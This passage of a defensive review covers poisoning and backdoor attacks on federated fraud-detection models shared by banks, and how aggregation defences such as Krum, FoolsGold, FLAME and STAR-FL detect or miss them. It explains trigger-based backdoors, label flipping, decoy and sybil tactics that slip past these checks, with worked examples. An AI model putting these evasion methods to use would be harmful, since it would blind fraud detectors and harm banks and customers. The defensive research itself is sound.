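# Detecting poisoned or manipulated model updates when financial institutions train a shared model

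## How banks train a shared model, and how a participant can corrupt it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several holders keep to themselves. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model's numbers to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. Google researchers coined the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. Banks have since become interested because fraud crosses from one bank to another, while privacy law and competition make it hard for them to pool customer records. A mule network, for instance, moves stolen money through a chain of accounts whose owners lend or sell access to criminals, and each bank sees only the transfers into and out of its own accounts. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) gives mule networks and account takeovers as examples of schemes that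 a bank training alone tends to miss.

The server cannot see the data behind a contribution, so a dishonest, hacked or careless bank can send changes that make the shared model worse or teach it to overlook certain payments. Researchers call this poisoning when it is deliberate. Defences fall into four groups. The server can compare the contributions in a round with one another, compare each with a trusted reference, compare each with the same sender's earlier ones, or combine them all in a way that limits any single sender's influence without identifying a culprit. Most researchers tested their defences on images, and bank data differ from images in ways that matter for all four groups.

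### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging, and the two best-documented bank trials still use it. A bank, branch or other institution that trains locally is a participant (the technical literature says "client"), and the server or body that combines the results is the coordinator. A round goes like this:

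1. The coordinator sends every participant the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Each participant trains that model on its own records. It works through them in small batches and after each batch shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors.
3. Each participant returns the outcome. The list of differences between the model it received and the model it ends up with is its update.
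4. The coordinator averages what it receives, giving more weight to participants with more data, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

In symbols:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

$w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that participant $k$ returns, and the update $\Delta_k$ is the difference between them. Participant $k$ holds $n_k$ records, and all $K$ participants together hold $n$. The weighting counts every record equally, whichever participant holds it. If each participant takes only one training step per round, the weighted average equals the step that a central trainer would take on the pooled data. With many local steps this holds only roughly, and McMahan and colleagues supported the shortcut with experiments. On images of handwritten digits, averaging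 two networks gave a bad model when they had started from different random numbers, but a model better than either when they had started from the same numbers, which is the reason for step 1.

The formula sets no limit on how far one participant can move the result. Suppose three banks hold 6 million, 3 million and 1 million transactions, giving them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For one number in the model, they return 2.2, 2.1 and 2.1, so the new value is 2.16. If the smallest bank wants the new value to be 1.0, it can return −9.5 instead, because 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.3 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 9.5 = 1.0. A coordinator comparing the three returns would notice this immediately, so a careful attacker would shift the value slightly in each round. The bank could also lie about its size. Claiming 90 million transactions would raise its weight from 0.1 to about 0.91 without its returning an unusual value, unless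 the coordinator could check the claim.

McMahan and colleagues explicitly put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. They counted it as good for privacy that the coordinator can average updates without knowing who sent them and need not keep an update after applying it. But a coordinator that wants to trace a bad update to a bank, or compare a bank's updates with its earlier ones, must know who sent each update and keep some record of what it contained.

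### Banks compared with phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes federations of devices, such as phones, from federations of organisations, such as medical and financial institutions. A phone federation may include from a million to ten billion devices. The coordinator cannot address a particular phone, a typical phone takes part only once, and at least 5% of the phones in a round are likely to drop out. A federation of organisations usually has between 2 and 100 participants. The coordinator can identify each one, nearly all are available at any time, and each can join every round and carry information over from one round to the next.

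A bank coordinator's job is easier in some ways because it can keep a file on every participant, write obligations into a contract, and call someone when an update looks strange. But having so few participants makes a bad update harder to identify. A handful of odd updates stands out among those from a thousand phones, whereas one bad participant among five banks is a fifth of the federation. If there are only two banks and their updates differ, there is no majority to indicate which one is at fault.

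Banks also differ from one another in size, customers and the fraud they attract, so their data are non-identical, or "non-IID". If records were dealt out to participants at random, a model's average error on each participant's records would, on average, match its error on all the records. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID when this doesn't hold, and the gap can be of any size. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the spread by simulating five banks with 200,000 payments each. The average payment is about $25,000 at one bank and about $1.77 million at another, and each bank sees a different mix of fraud. An honest bank with unusual customers will send unusual updates, so any method that treats unusual updates as suspect can wrongly flag it.

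### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Fraud is typically less than 1% of payments. In the federation simulated by Roth and colleagues, it ranges from 0.50% to 0.60% across banks. Such class imbalance, where one outcome is far rarer than the other, makes accuracy (the share of payments the model classifies correctly) nearly useless. One bank, Site-A, has 1,077 frauds among its 200,000 payments, so a model that never raises an alert is right 99.46% of the time.

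Fraud researchers therefore report precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, and recall, the share of frauds that the model catches. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low when either part is low, so a model cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Here are three hypothetical models applied to Site-A's payments. The third is the second model after an attacker has made it miss 100 frauds it used to catch, all from one mule network.

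| Model | Frauds caught (of 1,077) | False alerts | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alert | 0 | 0 | 99.46% | 0 |
| Working detector | 900 | 100 | 99.86% | 0.867 |
| Same detector, blind to one network | 800 | 100 | 99.81% | 0.809 |

The attack lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. F1 falls more noticeably, but it too would barely change if the network were smaller or if the coordinator's test data happened to contain none of the network's transfers.

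### What banks gain from taking part

Roth and colleagues, from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, the Royal Bank of Canada and the security firm DeepTempo, ran the most informative comparison so far. They used NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning, and a small neural network with three hidden layers. They injected four kinds of fraud into the artificial payments: a mismatch of location, a large payment from a very new account, sudden activity on a dormant account, and an abnormal number of transactions for the type of account. No single bank's training data contained all four. Banks training alone reached a mean F1 of 0.643. The shared model reached 0.903 after 20 rounds of federated averaging, and a model trained centrally on all the banks' data reached 0.925. Two other, more elaborate ways of combining the updates scored about the same as federated averaging (0.903 and 0.905).

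The local score is low partly because it averages over all four kinds of fraud, so a bank training alone lost points on kinds it had never seen. Roth and colleagues identify this as the main source of the gain from federation, and report that after federation the banks scored above 0.94 on fraud types missing from their own data. Real banks' experience of fraud probably overlaps more, so the benefit may be smaller. But the mechanism is plausible, and it also makes poisoning a concern. A bank that has never seen dormant-account fraud depends entirely on other banks' updates to detect it, and has no examples of its own to test whether it still can.

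The shared model settled within three to five rounds, which takes little computation but gives the coordinator few past updates by which to judge each bank. Roth and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about any one record. Each bank applied it by adding noise during local training. After 100 rounds, F1 was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 at a loose privacy setting (ε = 10) and 0.791 at a strict one (ε = 1).

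The researchers assumed that all participants behaved honestly and did not test poisoning. To address this assumption in later work, they suggest secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. This seems an odd remedy, since it protects banks from a coordinator that might inspect their individual updates, and makes a bad update harder to trace. They also say that validation on real transactions is necessary before deployment. J.P. Morgan's announcement of the results describes each institution as training on its own data, but all of that data was synthetic.

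The study grew out of an earlier trial by J.P. Morgan and BNY alone. In *Project AIKYA*, Upadhyay, Tickoo and colleagues gave one simulated bank training data with location anomalies and the other training data with account-age anomalies, so neither could at first detect what the other could. Between 25% and 35% of the rows were anomalous, far more than in real payments, so the trial provides little evidence about class imbalance. The most useful result is that both banks' models got markedly worse at detecting both kinds of anomaly after the first round of averaging. Performance began to recover in the second round, once each bank had retrained on its own data, and by the fourth round the shared model detected both kinds well. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the initial drop to the first round changing the model's parameters before it had learned enough from either bank. The digit experiments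 of McMahan and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that the banks had trained their models separately before the first round. Both banks were honest, so a coordinator that treated a sudden loss of performance as a sign of attack would have raised a false alarm in round one.

Larger trials are under way, but less detail about them has been published. Swift (2025), the cooperative that runs the messaging network for international payments, ran a trial with 13 institutions using ten million artificial transactions. It reports that a federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data, and it plans a second phase on real transactions. In Turkey, the credit bureau KKB and an artificial intelligence centre at Koç University have announced a project with five banks, which has no results yet. According to Habertürk's *Kredi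 başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği*, KKB will coordinate the training and the partners will test the system end to end on real bank data. The plan includes an evaluation of privacy protections but does not mention poisoned updates.

The Indian case is less clear. In 2025 the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which operates the country's main retail payment systems, launched a pilot of a "federated AI model" with four banks, according to its chief risk officer, Viswanath Krishnamurthy, in The New Indian Express' *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025). He said banks would share insights from their own fraud systems so that NPCI could compare risk scores, but it is unclear whether this involves model updates. Free Press Journal's *NPCI Pilots AI Model to Track Stolen Money in Real Time* describes an NPCI pilot for following stolen money between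 accounts, which may or may not be the same project. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked the finance ministry about an NPCI pilot. The ministry's reply, reprinted in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), lists a mule-account detector in use at 29 banks, a platform on which seven banks share data to train models, and a monitoring service that NPCI offers to all banks. It does not confirm a federated pilot, so the evidence for one is a single official's statement to reporters.

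### How an update goes wrong

**Flipped labels.** A fraud model learns from past transactions labelled fraudulent or legitimate. In a label-flipping attack, which requires no knowledge of the model, a participant relabels every training example of one class as another. At a bank, an employee might mark a mule network's transfers as legitimate before the local training run. The training software then runs normally, and its update trains the shared model to treat such transfers as legitimate.

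*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect using images divided at random among 50 participants. In one test the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. With 20% of participants malicious, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell by about 25 percentage points. With 40% malicious, it recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. One malicious bank in a federation of five is also 20%, though the image figures can't be assumed to hold for payments. The paper also found that the model could recover if poisoning stopped early, and that attackers did most damage when they took part often and in the late rounds. A malicious bank can do both because it takes part in every round, whereas a phone takes part only when the coordinator selects it.

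An attacker can **alter the update directly**, leaving the training data alone and editing the update's numbers before they go to the coordinator. An intruder on a bank's training server might change the numbers that determine how an account's age affects the fraud score, so that the shared model stops treating a large payment from an hours-old account as suspicious. This takes more skill than relabelling data but gives finer control. The survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, describes how such attacks have developed since the early work on label-flipping. Some push the model in a consistent direction over many rounds, so that small changes add up. Others alter only a few influential numbers, or copy the statistical pattern of honest updates.

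In a **backdoor** attack, the attacker trains the model to make errors only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. In a payment model, the trigger might be a certain code in the reference field or an amount ending in a particular number of cents. The model scores all other payments normally, so tests on ordinary transactions don't reveal the backdoor, and anyone who knows the trigger can send money past the detector. An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or by altering the update. Zeng and colleagues describe clean-label versions, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, and versions that spread the trigger over several participants.

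**An honest data fault.** A bank might record amounts in cents while the others use dollars. It might also train on a fraudulent payment as legitimate because it learns of the fraud only weeks later. Upadhyay and colleagues found that models could not learn properly when each bank normalised its figures differently, even with two cooperative banks and artificial data. They got around this by giving both banks a special set of records for calibration, but they regard agreeing on a common scale securely as an open problem. They also mislabelled 10% of the anomalous rows as normal to make the data realistic.

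No detector can always distinguish an honest error from deliberate manipulation by examining updates. A bank that has not yet discovered a mule network and a bank whose employee is hiding one may hold the same transfers with the same wrong labels, in which case their updates will be identical. A detector can flag an update or a participant as suspect, but finding out whether anyone meant harm requires an investigation inside the bank, with access to the records that federated learning keeps there.

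### Who might have a motive

There is no publicly documented case of someone poisoning a model that banks train together, so any account of motive is mostly inference. Tolpegin and colleagues consider participants that an attacker controls outright, has broken into, or has bribed. A bank's management seems the least likely culprit, because the bank would normally rely on the shared model itself. It could still try to weaken a rival's defences while keeping a better private model, but the coordinator knows its identity and it would have a great deal to lose. Criminals who profit from a particular kind of fraud have a clearer motive, since they benefit if the model overlooks it. They could break into the least secure bank's systems or pay someone who works there.

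There is at least a close parallel for the bribed employee. On 29 July 2025, police in Surat, India, arrested seven employees of RBL Bank and one former employee for allegedly helping to source mule accounts in return for money, according to a March 2026 finance ministry reply to parliament that appears in TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026). Nobody has suggested that the employees tampered with a model. But people who would take money to help open mule accounts might also take money to label the accounts' transfers as legitimate, and if their bank were in a federation, those false labels would be enough to poison its update.

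## Position one: compare the updates of one round with one another

When a bribed employee mislabels a mule network's transfers, the coordinator sees the result only as numbers in one bank's update. The most direct check is to compare that update with the others from the same round. The coordinator must see each bank's update separately, but it does not need its own transaction data, records on the bank or knowledge of the attacker's goal. The check can also start in the first round, which is useful when training is as short as it was in the simulation by NVIDIA and its partner banks.

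### Why a harmful update should stand out

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average is safe against even one bad participant. If the coordinator gives participant $i$ the weight $\lambda_i$, and participant $n$ knows what the others will send, it can force the result to be any $U$ it likes by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i$$

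The small bank that returned −9.5 in the earlier example was following this formula. But −9.5 was also an absurd number to send when the other banks sent 2.2 and 2.1, and the case for comparing updates rests on that. Suppose that all $n$ participants have equal weight, that the others' updates average $m$, and that the last participant sends $v$. The average of all of them is then

$$m + \frac{v-m}{n}$$

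so to move the shared model by a given amount in one round, a participant has to send an update $n$ times that far from the others' average. An attacker can't do more harm in a round without also becoming more conspicuous.

In this example, five equally weighted banks each send an update of two numbers. Real updates contain thousands or millions, but two are enough to show how the methods work. Banks A, B and C send (1.0, 0.9), (1.1, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1). Bank D is also honest but has unusual customers, and sends (0.2, 1.6). Bank E sends a manipulated update, (−2, −2). The average of the four honest updates is (0.80, 1.15), and including E lowers it to (0.24, 0.52). This shift of (−0.56, −0.63) is exactly one fifth of the way from the honest average to E's update.

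To shift the average by a given amount, one phone among a thousand has to deviate by a thousand times that amount, while one bank among five has to deviate by only five times. A fivefold deviation should still be visible if the honest banks roughly agree. The comparison can also detect unintentional errors, such as a bank recording amounts in cents rather than dollars. The conference version of the same work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biased local data as causes of bad updates, along with attackers.

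### Length

The simplest signal is the length of the update, which measures how far a participant would move the model, whatever the direction:

$$\lVert \Delta_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_{i,k}^2}$$

The honest banks' updates have lengths of 1.35 (A), 1.49 (B), 1.42 (C) and 1.61 (D), and E's has a length of 2.83. Comparing lengths is a good way to catch an attacker who scales up a poisoned update to outweigh the honest ones.

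A fixed limit doesn't work well, because honest updates get shorter as the model settles. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) observed this on three datasets in *FLAME*. Their defence therefore sets the limit each round at the median length and shrinks any longer update to fit. In the example, the median length is B's, 1.49. E shrinks to (−1.05, −1.05), and D gets slightly shorter. The average of all five updates becomes (0.43, 0.68), which is better than (0.24, 0.52) but still far from the honest result.

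Comparing only lengths would not catch E if it sent (−1, −1). That update's length is 1.41, in the middle of the honest range, but it would still push the model backwards.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Distance between updates takes account of both length and direction. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding participants can defeat a coordinator that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update, which drags the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends that shifted centre as its own update. If D sent (−20, −20) and E sent (−4.25, −4.25), E's total would be about 662 and A's about 932, so the coordinator would choose E.

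Their solution, Krum, ignores the distant updates. (Engineers call arbitrary failures "Byzantine", and Krum was a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) The coordinator assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ participants are bad and gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

$N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score wins. With five banks and $f=1$, each score adds up the two smallest squared distances in the bank's row:

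| | A | B | C | D | E | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.13 | 17.41 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.02 | – | 0.05 | 1.17 | 18.61 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.74 | 18.02 | 0.10 |
| D | 1.13 | 1.17 | 0.74 | – | 17.80 | 1.87 |
| E | 17.41 | 18.61 | 18.02 | 17.80 | – | 35.21 |

A and B tie, the tie goes to the participant listed first, and the shared model moves by A's (1.0, 0.9).

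Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, which *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes as $n \ge 2f+3$. The Turkish project, with five banks, could therefore tolerate one bad participant, a federation of twelve could tolerate four, and Swift's trial, with 13 institutions, could tolerate five. A federation of four or fewer can't tolerate any. The condition ensures that the $n-f-2$ neighbours that count towards a score include at least one honest update, even if they also include all $f$ bad ones. If the coordinator set $f=2$ with five banks, each score would depend on a single neighbour. Two colluding banks could then send identical updates that score zero, and Krum would select one of them.

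The number of banks isn't the only condition. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they scatter little compared with the step the model ought to take:

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta^2 = 2(n-f) + \frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(n-f-1)-1\big]}{n-2f-2}$$

Here $g$ is the correct step, $d$ is how many numbers an update contains, and the scatter, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, is the typical distance of an honest update from $g$. For five banks with one bad, $\eta$ is 4.24, so the scatter has to stay below about 24% of the length of $g$. For twelve with four bad, $\eta$ is 12.3 and the limit is about 8%. In the example, the four honest updates scatter by about 0.44 around an average of length 1.40, which is 32%. A, B and C alone would scatter by only 8%, but D, which is also honest, raises the scatter above the 24%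 limit, so the proof doesn't cover these five banks. Krum still rejects E here, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

The condition also gets harder to meet as training goes on, because the correct step shrinks while the scatter may not. Blanchard and colleagues say that bad participants can exploit this scatter once the model is nearly finished. Tolpegin and colleagues found that poisoning did the most damage in late rounds, which is consistent with this.

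Despite this, Krum is the most common rule in work on robust aggregation, according to *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025). Researchers also use a variant, analysed in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), that discards the $f$ farthest updates instead of $f+1$. Under this variant, each score in the example adds up three distances, D counts as a neighbour of the other honest banks, and the rule selects C, with a score of 0.84.

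### Where to draw the line

Choosing a single update discards all the others. This is a serious drawback for fraud detection, because much of the gain from federation comes from kinds of fraud that only some banks have seen. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also proposed a version that selects several updates and averages them, although their proof doesn't cover selecting more than one when there are five banks and $f=1$. Later researchers usually test a form called Multi-Krum, in which the coordinator drops the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

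With one exclusion, the five banks get (0.80, 1.15), which is the honest average. With two, D is also removed and the result is (1.0, 1.0). A fixed cut-off on the score has the same problem, since any value between 1.87 and 35.21 removes only E, while any value between 0.10 and 1.87 removes D too. D's score is about 19 times C's, and E's is about 19 times D's, so neither gap is a more natural place for the cut-off, and someone has to decide in advance how different an honest bank may be.

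The problem remains even when everyone is honest. If E sent (1.0, 1.0), D would have the highest score, 1.74, and a coordinator still using $f=1$ would reject D's update.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. They write $\hat f$ for the number of bad participants the coordinator allows for and $f$ for the actual number. If $\hat f$ is too low, the result can be arbitrarily bad. If it is high enough, they bound the squared distance between the combined update and the honest average by $\kappa$ times the honest updates' mean squared scatter, and they prove that no method can get $\kappa$ below

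$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

For twelve banks that are all honest, this floor is 0.09 if the coordinator allows for one bad bank and 0.5 if it allows for four. Differences between the banks multiply the effect of this allowance, so it adds the most loss in a federation of very different banks. These are worst-case results, and the average loss could be much smaller.

To show that the floor is nearly attainable, Chen and colleagues add a mixing step before Krum. This step replaces each update with the average of its $n-\hat f$ nearest updates, itself included. For the five banks with $\hat f=1$, the updates of A, B, C and D all become (0.80, 1.15), E's becomes (0.03, 0.40), and Krum returns the average of the honest updates, including D's. With $\hat f=2$, the updates of A, B and C all become (1.0, 1.0), Krum chooses that value, and D's contribution is lost again.

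### Direction

Two updates can point the same way even if one is much longer. Cosine similarity measures this:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for updates in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A, B and C have similarities of at least 0.988 with one another. D's similarities with them range from 0.76 to 0.85. E's similarities are below −0.99 with A, B and C, and −0.79 with D.

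Comparing directions can catch updates that a length check misses, since (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) have the same cosine similarity to any other update. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, give two reasons for preferring direction to distance. An attacker can change an update's length freely but can't change its direction without weakening the attack, and honest lengths vary anyway with settings such as the local learning rate. Whether the coordinator keeps D still depends on the threshold it chooses. D passes if an update must have a similarity of 0.8 with at least one other bank's update, but fails if the threshold is 0.9.

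An update can contain millions of numbers, so changing a few important ones hardly alters the angle between it and the other updates. Several methods therefore compare only part of each update. Fung and colleagues compare the model's output layer, where the numbers act directly on its predictions.

### When similarity is the warning sign

Fung and colleagues considered a different attacker, who joins the federation under many false identities, known as sybils. Their first experiment used handwritten digits and ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit. One attacker with 1s labelled as 7s made the shared model classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two attackers raised this to 96.2%. Distance methods suit this case badly because the sybils' updates are close together and the honest ones are far apart. On data that differed between participants in this way, Multi-Krum removed honest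 participants even though Fung and colleagues had given it the exact number of attackers. It also failed once sybils made up more than 33% of participants, though Krum's condition permits almost half.

Their defence, FoolsGold, therefore treats excessive similarity as suspicious. Honest participants have different data, so their updates should differ, while sybils train towards the same false goal. Krum relies on the opposite assumption, that honest updates agree and bad ones stray. FoolsGold finds each participant's highest cosine similarity with any other and reduces its weight accordingly:

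$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i}\,\cos(H_i, H_j)$$

$H_i$ can be the current update or the sum of the participant's updates so far. The coordinator divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest, so at least one participant keeps full weight, then applies a steep curve that pushes small weights to 0 and large ones to 1. A "pardoning" step reduces the penalty for a participant that resembles a suspect but is less similar to the group overall.

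FoolsGold fails on the five banks. A and B are almost parallel, so their $\alpha$ is practically zero. C gets 0.01, D gets 0.15 and E gets 1.79. After the rescaling and the curve, and without the pardoning step, E has full weight and the four honest banks have none. The example is unfair to FoolsGold because honest updates would be much less parallel in a real model with many more numbers. But Fung and colleagues say that the method can't stop a lone attacker like E.

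The FoolsGold tests covered digits, faces, product reviews and KDDCup, a set of network-intrusion records. KDDCup is the closest to payment data. Its records are table rows with 41 features, and its 23 classes range in size from 5 examples to more than 280,000. The attackers labelled rare malicious traffic as normal, much as a fraud ring would label its transfers. FoolsGold stopped most attacks by groups, including one on the digits in which 990 sybils faced 10 honest participants. It did worst against single attackers, and in one such test, on KDDCup, it wrongly penalised an honest participant for colluding with the attacker.

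Banks can't easily join a federation under false names, so sybils are less of a worry than they are among phones. A criminal group with helpers in several banks, or an intruder in software that several banks share, could still produce the same pattern. But two honest subsidiaries of one banking group might send updates that are just as similar. Fung and colleagues suggest using both kinds of test. On the digits, FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum set to $f=1$ stopped five sybils and a lone attacker at the same time, which neither method could do alone.

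### Clusters

The coordinator can sort updates into groups instead of scoring them one by one. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) starts with the individual numbers in an update. For each number, it splits the participants' values into two clusters. If the cluster centres are farther apart than a threshold, it counts that number as indicative of poisoning. It then clusters the participants on the indicative numbers alone and treats the majority cluster as honest and the other as suspicious.

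In the example, both numbers separate E from the rest, with centres 2.80 apart on the first number and 3.15 apart on the second, and D is grouped with the honest banks. Without E, the result depends on the threshold again. D's first number is 0.8 from the centre of the other three and its second is 0.6 away, so a threshold of 0.7 makes the first number indicative and D the suspect.

Shen and colleagues tested Auror on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 10% to 30% of participants mislabelling their data. Auror found all the malicious participants, and the model trained without them lost at most 3% in accuracy. This is probably the clearest result in favour of comparing updates. However, the method requires attackers to be a minority and to exceed a minimum number, which depends on the dataset. Fewer attackers than that don't produce a distinct second cluster.

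Nguyen and colleagues object to always removing the smaller of two clusters, because this removes honest participants when nobody is attacking. An attacker who controls several participants can also exploit the rule by having some of them send extreme updates as decoys. The decoys fill one cluster, and the subtler poisoned updates share the other with the honest ones. Among the five banks, if D were also malicious, E would serve as its decoy, because splitting the banks into two clusters separates E from the other four.

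FLAME instead looks for one cluster containing more than half the participants and treats everything outside it as an outlier. Its clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, uses cosine distances to find dense groups, and the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. With five banks, the cluster needs at least three members. A, B and C are enough, so D could end up outside with E. FLAME then shrinks long updates to the median length, as described above, and adds random noise to the shared model to drown out any remaining backdoor.

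An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues illustrates what the clustering contributes. They used traffic from internet-connected household devices, with 40 attackers among 100 participants, and added the same small amount of noise each time. With noise alone, the backdoor worked on 100% of the attackers' chosen inputs. Adding clustering reduced this to 0%, but accuracy on ordinary traffic fell to 80.5%. Shrinking the long updates as well brought accuracy back to 100%. In another test on the same data, 40 attackers planted up to eight backdoors. About 95% of the models FLAME excluded were poisoned, and all those it admitted were honest.

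They also compared the defences against an attack that keeps poisoned models close to honest ones during training. The figures are the percentage of the attackers' chosen inputs on which the backdoor worked:

| Defence | Word prediction (Reddit) | Images (CIFAR-10) | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Krum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Auror | 100 | 100 | 100 |
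| FLAME | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the images, Krum, FoolsGold and Auror did worse than no defence. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such methods removed many honest updates and too few poisoned ones, which increased the attackers' share of the remainder. FoolsGold succeeded only on the Reddit data, where each participant holds a different user's posts and honest updates therefore differ. A coordinator that makes the wrong assumption about its honest participants can thus make an attack stronger.

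The table calls for some caution because Nguyen and colleagues reimplemented the rival defences themselves, and FLAME's zeros come from all three of its stages combined. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures, which makes it hard to compare methods or judge whether they suit a real application. Of the data used in these tests, network traffic is the closest to payments.

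### Which cluster to distrust

Tabassum and Wu warn in *STAR-FL* (August 2026) that the smaller cluster does not necessarily contain the malicious updates. Their method uses only the last layer of each update because, they argue, an attacker linking a trigger to a false label mostly has to change that layer. It reduces the layer to two numbers per participant with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the updates vary most, and splits the participants into two clusters. It then computes the average cosine similarity within each cluster and flags the one with the higher average, on the same reasoning as FoolsGold.

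That would be the wrong choice for the five banks, which split into two clusters, E alone and the four honest banks. E has no other bank in its cluster to be compared with, so only the honest cluster has an average similarity. The warning about small clusters is sound, but the replacement rule relies on there being several attackers who resemble one another more than honest participants do.

STAR-FL has two more parts. One compares each update with the same participant's past updates. The other reverses the shared model's movement on any parameter where too few participants agree on the sign. In the article's text, the coordinator removes an update if both detection checks flag it, but in the pseudocode one flag is enough. This difference is important for banks because the stricter rule in the pseudocode would exclude more honest participants.

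All the tests used images divided among 20 participants, half of whom took part in each round. Attackers added a small plus sign to pictures and relabelled sandals as sneakers, dogs as horses and beds as beetles. Attack success is the share of marked pictures that the model put in the attackers' chosen class. The results below are for tests in which 30% of participants were malicious.

| Images | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FoolsGold | Attack success, STAR-FL | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, STAR-FL |
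|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 39.5% | 3.6% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 4.1% | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 43.0% | 7.0% | 59.3% | 53.6% |

The protection is strong but lowers accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. Attacks that multiplied the poisoned updates, or divided the trigger among three attackers, succeeded at most 5.1% of the time on the first two datasets.

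To test the comparison of updates by itself, Tabassum and Wu switched off the other parts of their method, with 10% of participants malicious. Clustering alone held attack success to 2.0% on clothing and 4.6% on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 92.1% and 78.2%. The sign rule alone, which doesn't identify attackers, stopped the attack about as well (1.3% and 4.7%), but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 75.3%. The comparison therefore seems to help by preserving accuracy, but it is less clear whether it found the attackers. With two attackers among 20 participants, and half the participants taking part in each round, about three rounds in four include at most one attacker, yet the clustering method flags one of its two clusters every round. Tabassum and Wu measured accuracy and attack success, which don't show how many honest participants the method excluded.

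The results also got worse when participants' data differed. For these tests, Tabassum and Wu let the data determine the number of clusters and dropped a step that rejects outliers, to avoid excluding honest participants. In the more uneven of the two ways they divided the data, with 30% of participants malicious, attack success rose to 20.1% on the clothing dataset and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 79.2% and 42.7%.

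## Position two: compare each update with a trusted reference or a learned model of honest behaviour

Most methods that compare updates only with one another need the honest participants to be a majority and to agree reasonably well. If an intruder controls the training servers of three banks out of five, most of the updates are manipulated, and a method that keeps the largest cluster will throw out the two honest banks. The coordinator can avoid this problem by comparing each update with something from outside the round, such as an update computed from data it trusts or a model of what honest updates normally look like.

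Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) make the best case for this approach in *FLTrust*. They argue that comparison within a round fails because the coordinator has no "root of trust". Any participant could be malicious, so the coordinator cannot tell from what they send which of them to believe. If the coordinator has some clean data of its own, it can score each update against that data alone, and the score does not depend on how many other participants are malicious.

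### A small clean dataset held by the coordinator

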